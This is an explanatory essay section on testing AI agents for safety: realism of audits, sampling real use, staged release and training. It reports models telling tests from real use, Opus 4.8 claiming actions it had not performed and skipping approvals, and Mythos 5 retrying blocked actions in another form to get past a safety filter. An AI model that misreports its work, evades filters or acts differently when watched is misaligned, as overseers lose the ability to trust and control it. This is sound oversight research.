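Testers who can't replay real use can try to make invented scenarios more convincing. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this in audits where one AI model plays both the user and the computer system for another. The auditing model drafted four versions of each move and revised each version twice, using advice from a copy of the tested model on how to make it look real. The tested model then compared whole audit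 transcripts with transcripts of real use.

| Tested model | Ordinary audit judged more realistic than real use | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

All four models could still pick out most audits, since a model that couldn't tell the difference would score 50%. The revisions took about as much computing as extending an audit from 30 turns to 235. They also pulled the audits away from their purpose, because the most realistic next move is often uneventful. For GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the audit's subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73.

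The extra realism still helped, because it brought out different faults. In the revised audits, Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not performed and skipped required approvals, the kind of carelessness that dramatic scenarios tend to miss. In coding tests, Ahlqvist and colleagues also ran the models inside the software that real users have. With that change, audits of Sonnet 4.6 won 21% of comparisons, up from 9%, but audits of the other four models won at most 3%.

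Realism creates a further problem if developers also train models on convincing fakes. A model trained on a thousand fake bank websites can reasonably treat a real one as possibly fake. Realistic details then stop being useful evidence that a situation is real, just as the phrase "this is not a drill" stops being useful when people say it in drills.

### Sampling real use

Developers can also examine a sample of real work, as airlines do with LOSA and flight recorders. This measures the rate in use directly, without estimating what the model believed.

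The main drawback of studying real use is that any harm has already happened. The developer also needs users' permission to read their agents' work, and the users who agree may not be typical. An outside auditor without such access can use public conversations instead. When Williams and colleagues did this with an older public collection of chats, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

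Reviews can miss rare harm. If reviewers find no serious case in 10,000 tasks, the true rate could still be about three in 10,000, which would mean 300 serious cases a day for an agent that handles a million tasks daily. Reviewers can also fail to recognize harm. For example, an AI monitor can wrongly conclude from an agent's reasoning that a real attack is only a simulation.

### Staged release with limited permissions

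A developer can give a new agent to a few users, restrict what it can access, and widen that access as evidence accumulates. OpenAI did this with a model built for long tasks. During limited internal use, staff saw failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks, and then restored limited access. Its first safeguards interrupted work unnecessarily, and this approach usually slows work.

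Limits on an agent work only if they block the actions they are meant to block. One mode of Anthropic's coding product has a filter that reviews each proposed action, and Anthropic tested this filter on the break-ins it had recorded. The filter would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. When the filter blocked Mythos 5 in replays, the model often tried a similar action in another form.

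A clean record under tight limits is also weaker evidence of an agent's caution, because the limits prevent some mistakes. An agent that can only read files will never delete one, however careless it is. Similarly, a unit's safety record on a firing range partly reflects the caution of the range staff. Testers therefore need to observe the agent for a further period each time they widen its permissions.

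### Training an agent to act as if the stakes were real

More realistic tests are meant to close the gap between *q* and *u*, while training can be used to narrow the gap between *F* and *A*. If an agent respected limits equally in games and on real systems, its beliefs about which of the two it was in would no longer matter for safety.

Anthropic has built training tasks that put a legitimate obstacle in the way of an existing task and reward the model only for accepting that it cannot finish. While developing Mythos 5, the company trained one version with early forms of these tasks and one without. It worried that the tasks made the model lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable, so it released that one. That version's training also penalized unnecessary questions to the user. Anthropic now thinks leaving the tasks out was a mistake.

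In a later experiment, the company resumed training from a point midway through Mythos 5's training. At that point, the model's median score for biased reasoning was 6 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. A version trained on more of these tasks scored 2, compared with 4 for the released model.

Another approach is to try to keep the model from using test cues. In *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained open-weight models so that simple detectors could no longer tell from a chosen part of the models' internal activity whether they were being tested. In constructed examples, this reduced misbehavior that depended on the setting, with no measurable loss of usefulness. But sometimes the misbehavior disappeared while the cue was still readable, and the misbehavior could return with stronger training. The paper concludes that the method makes such behavior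 harder but can't guarantee its absence.

Both kinds of training have practical drawbacks. An agent that treats every target as real may refuse a legitimate exercise, and developers need models to attack practice targets to find out how dangerous the models' hacking skills are. An agent that can't tell practice from live work can't take extra care when someone could get hurt.

A model may also learn only what graders reward in this kind of task. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehavior may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its underlying preferences. Anthropic's improvement from 6 to 2 came from simulated scenarios, so Anthropic still has to find out whether it carries over to real systems.
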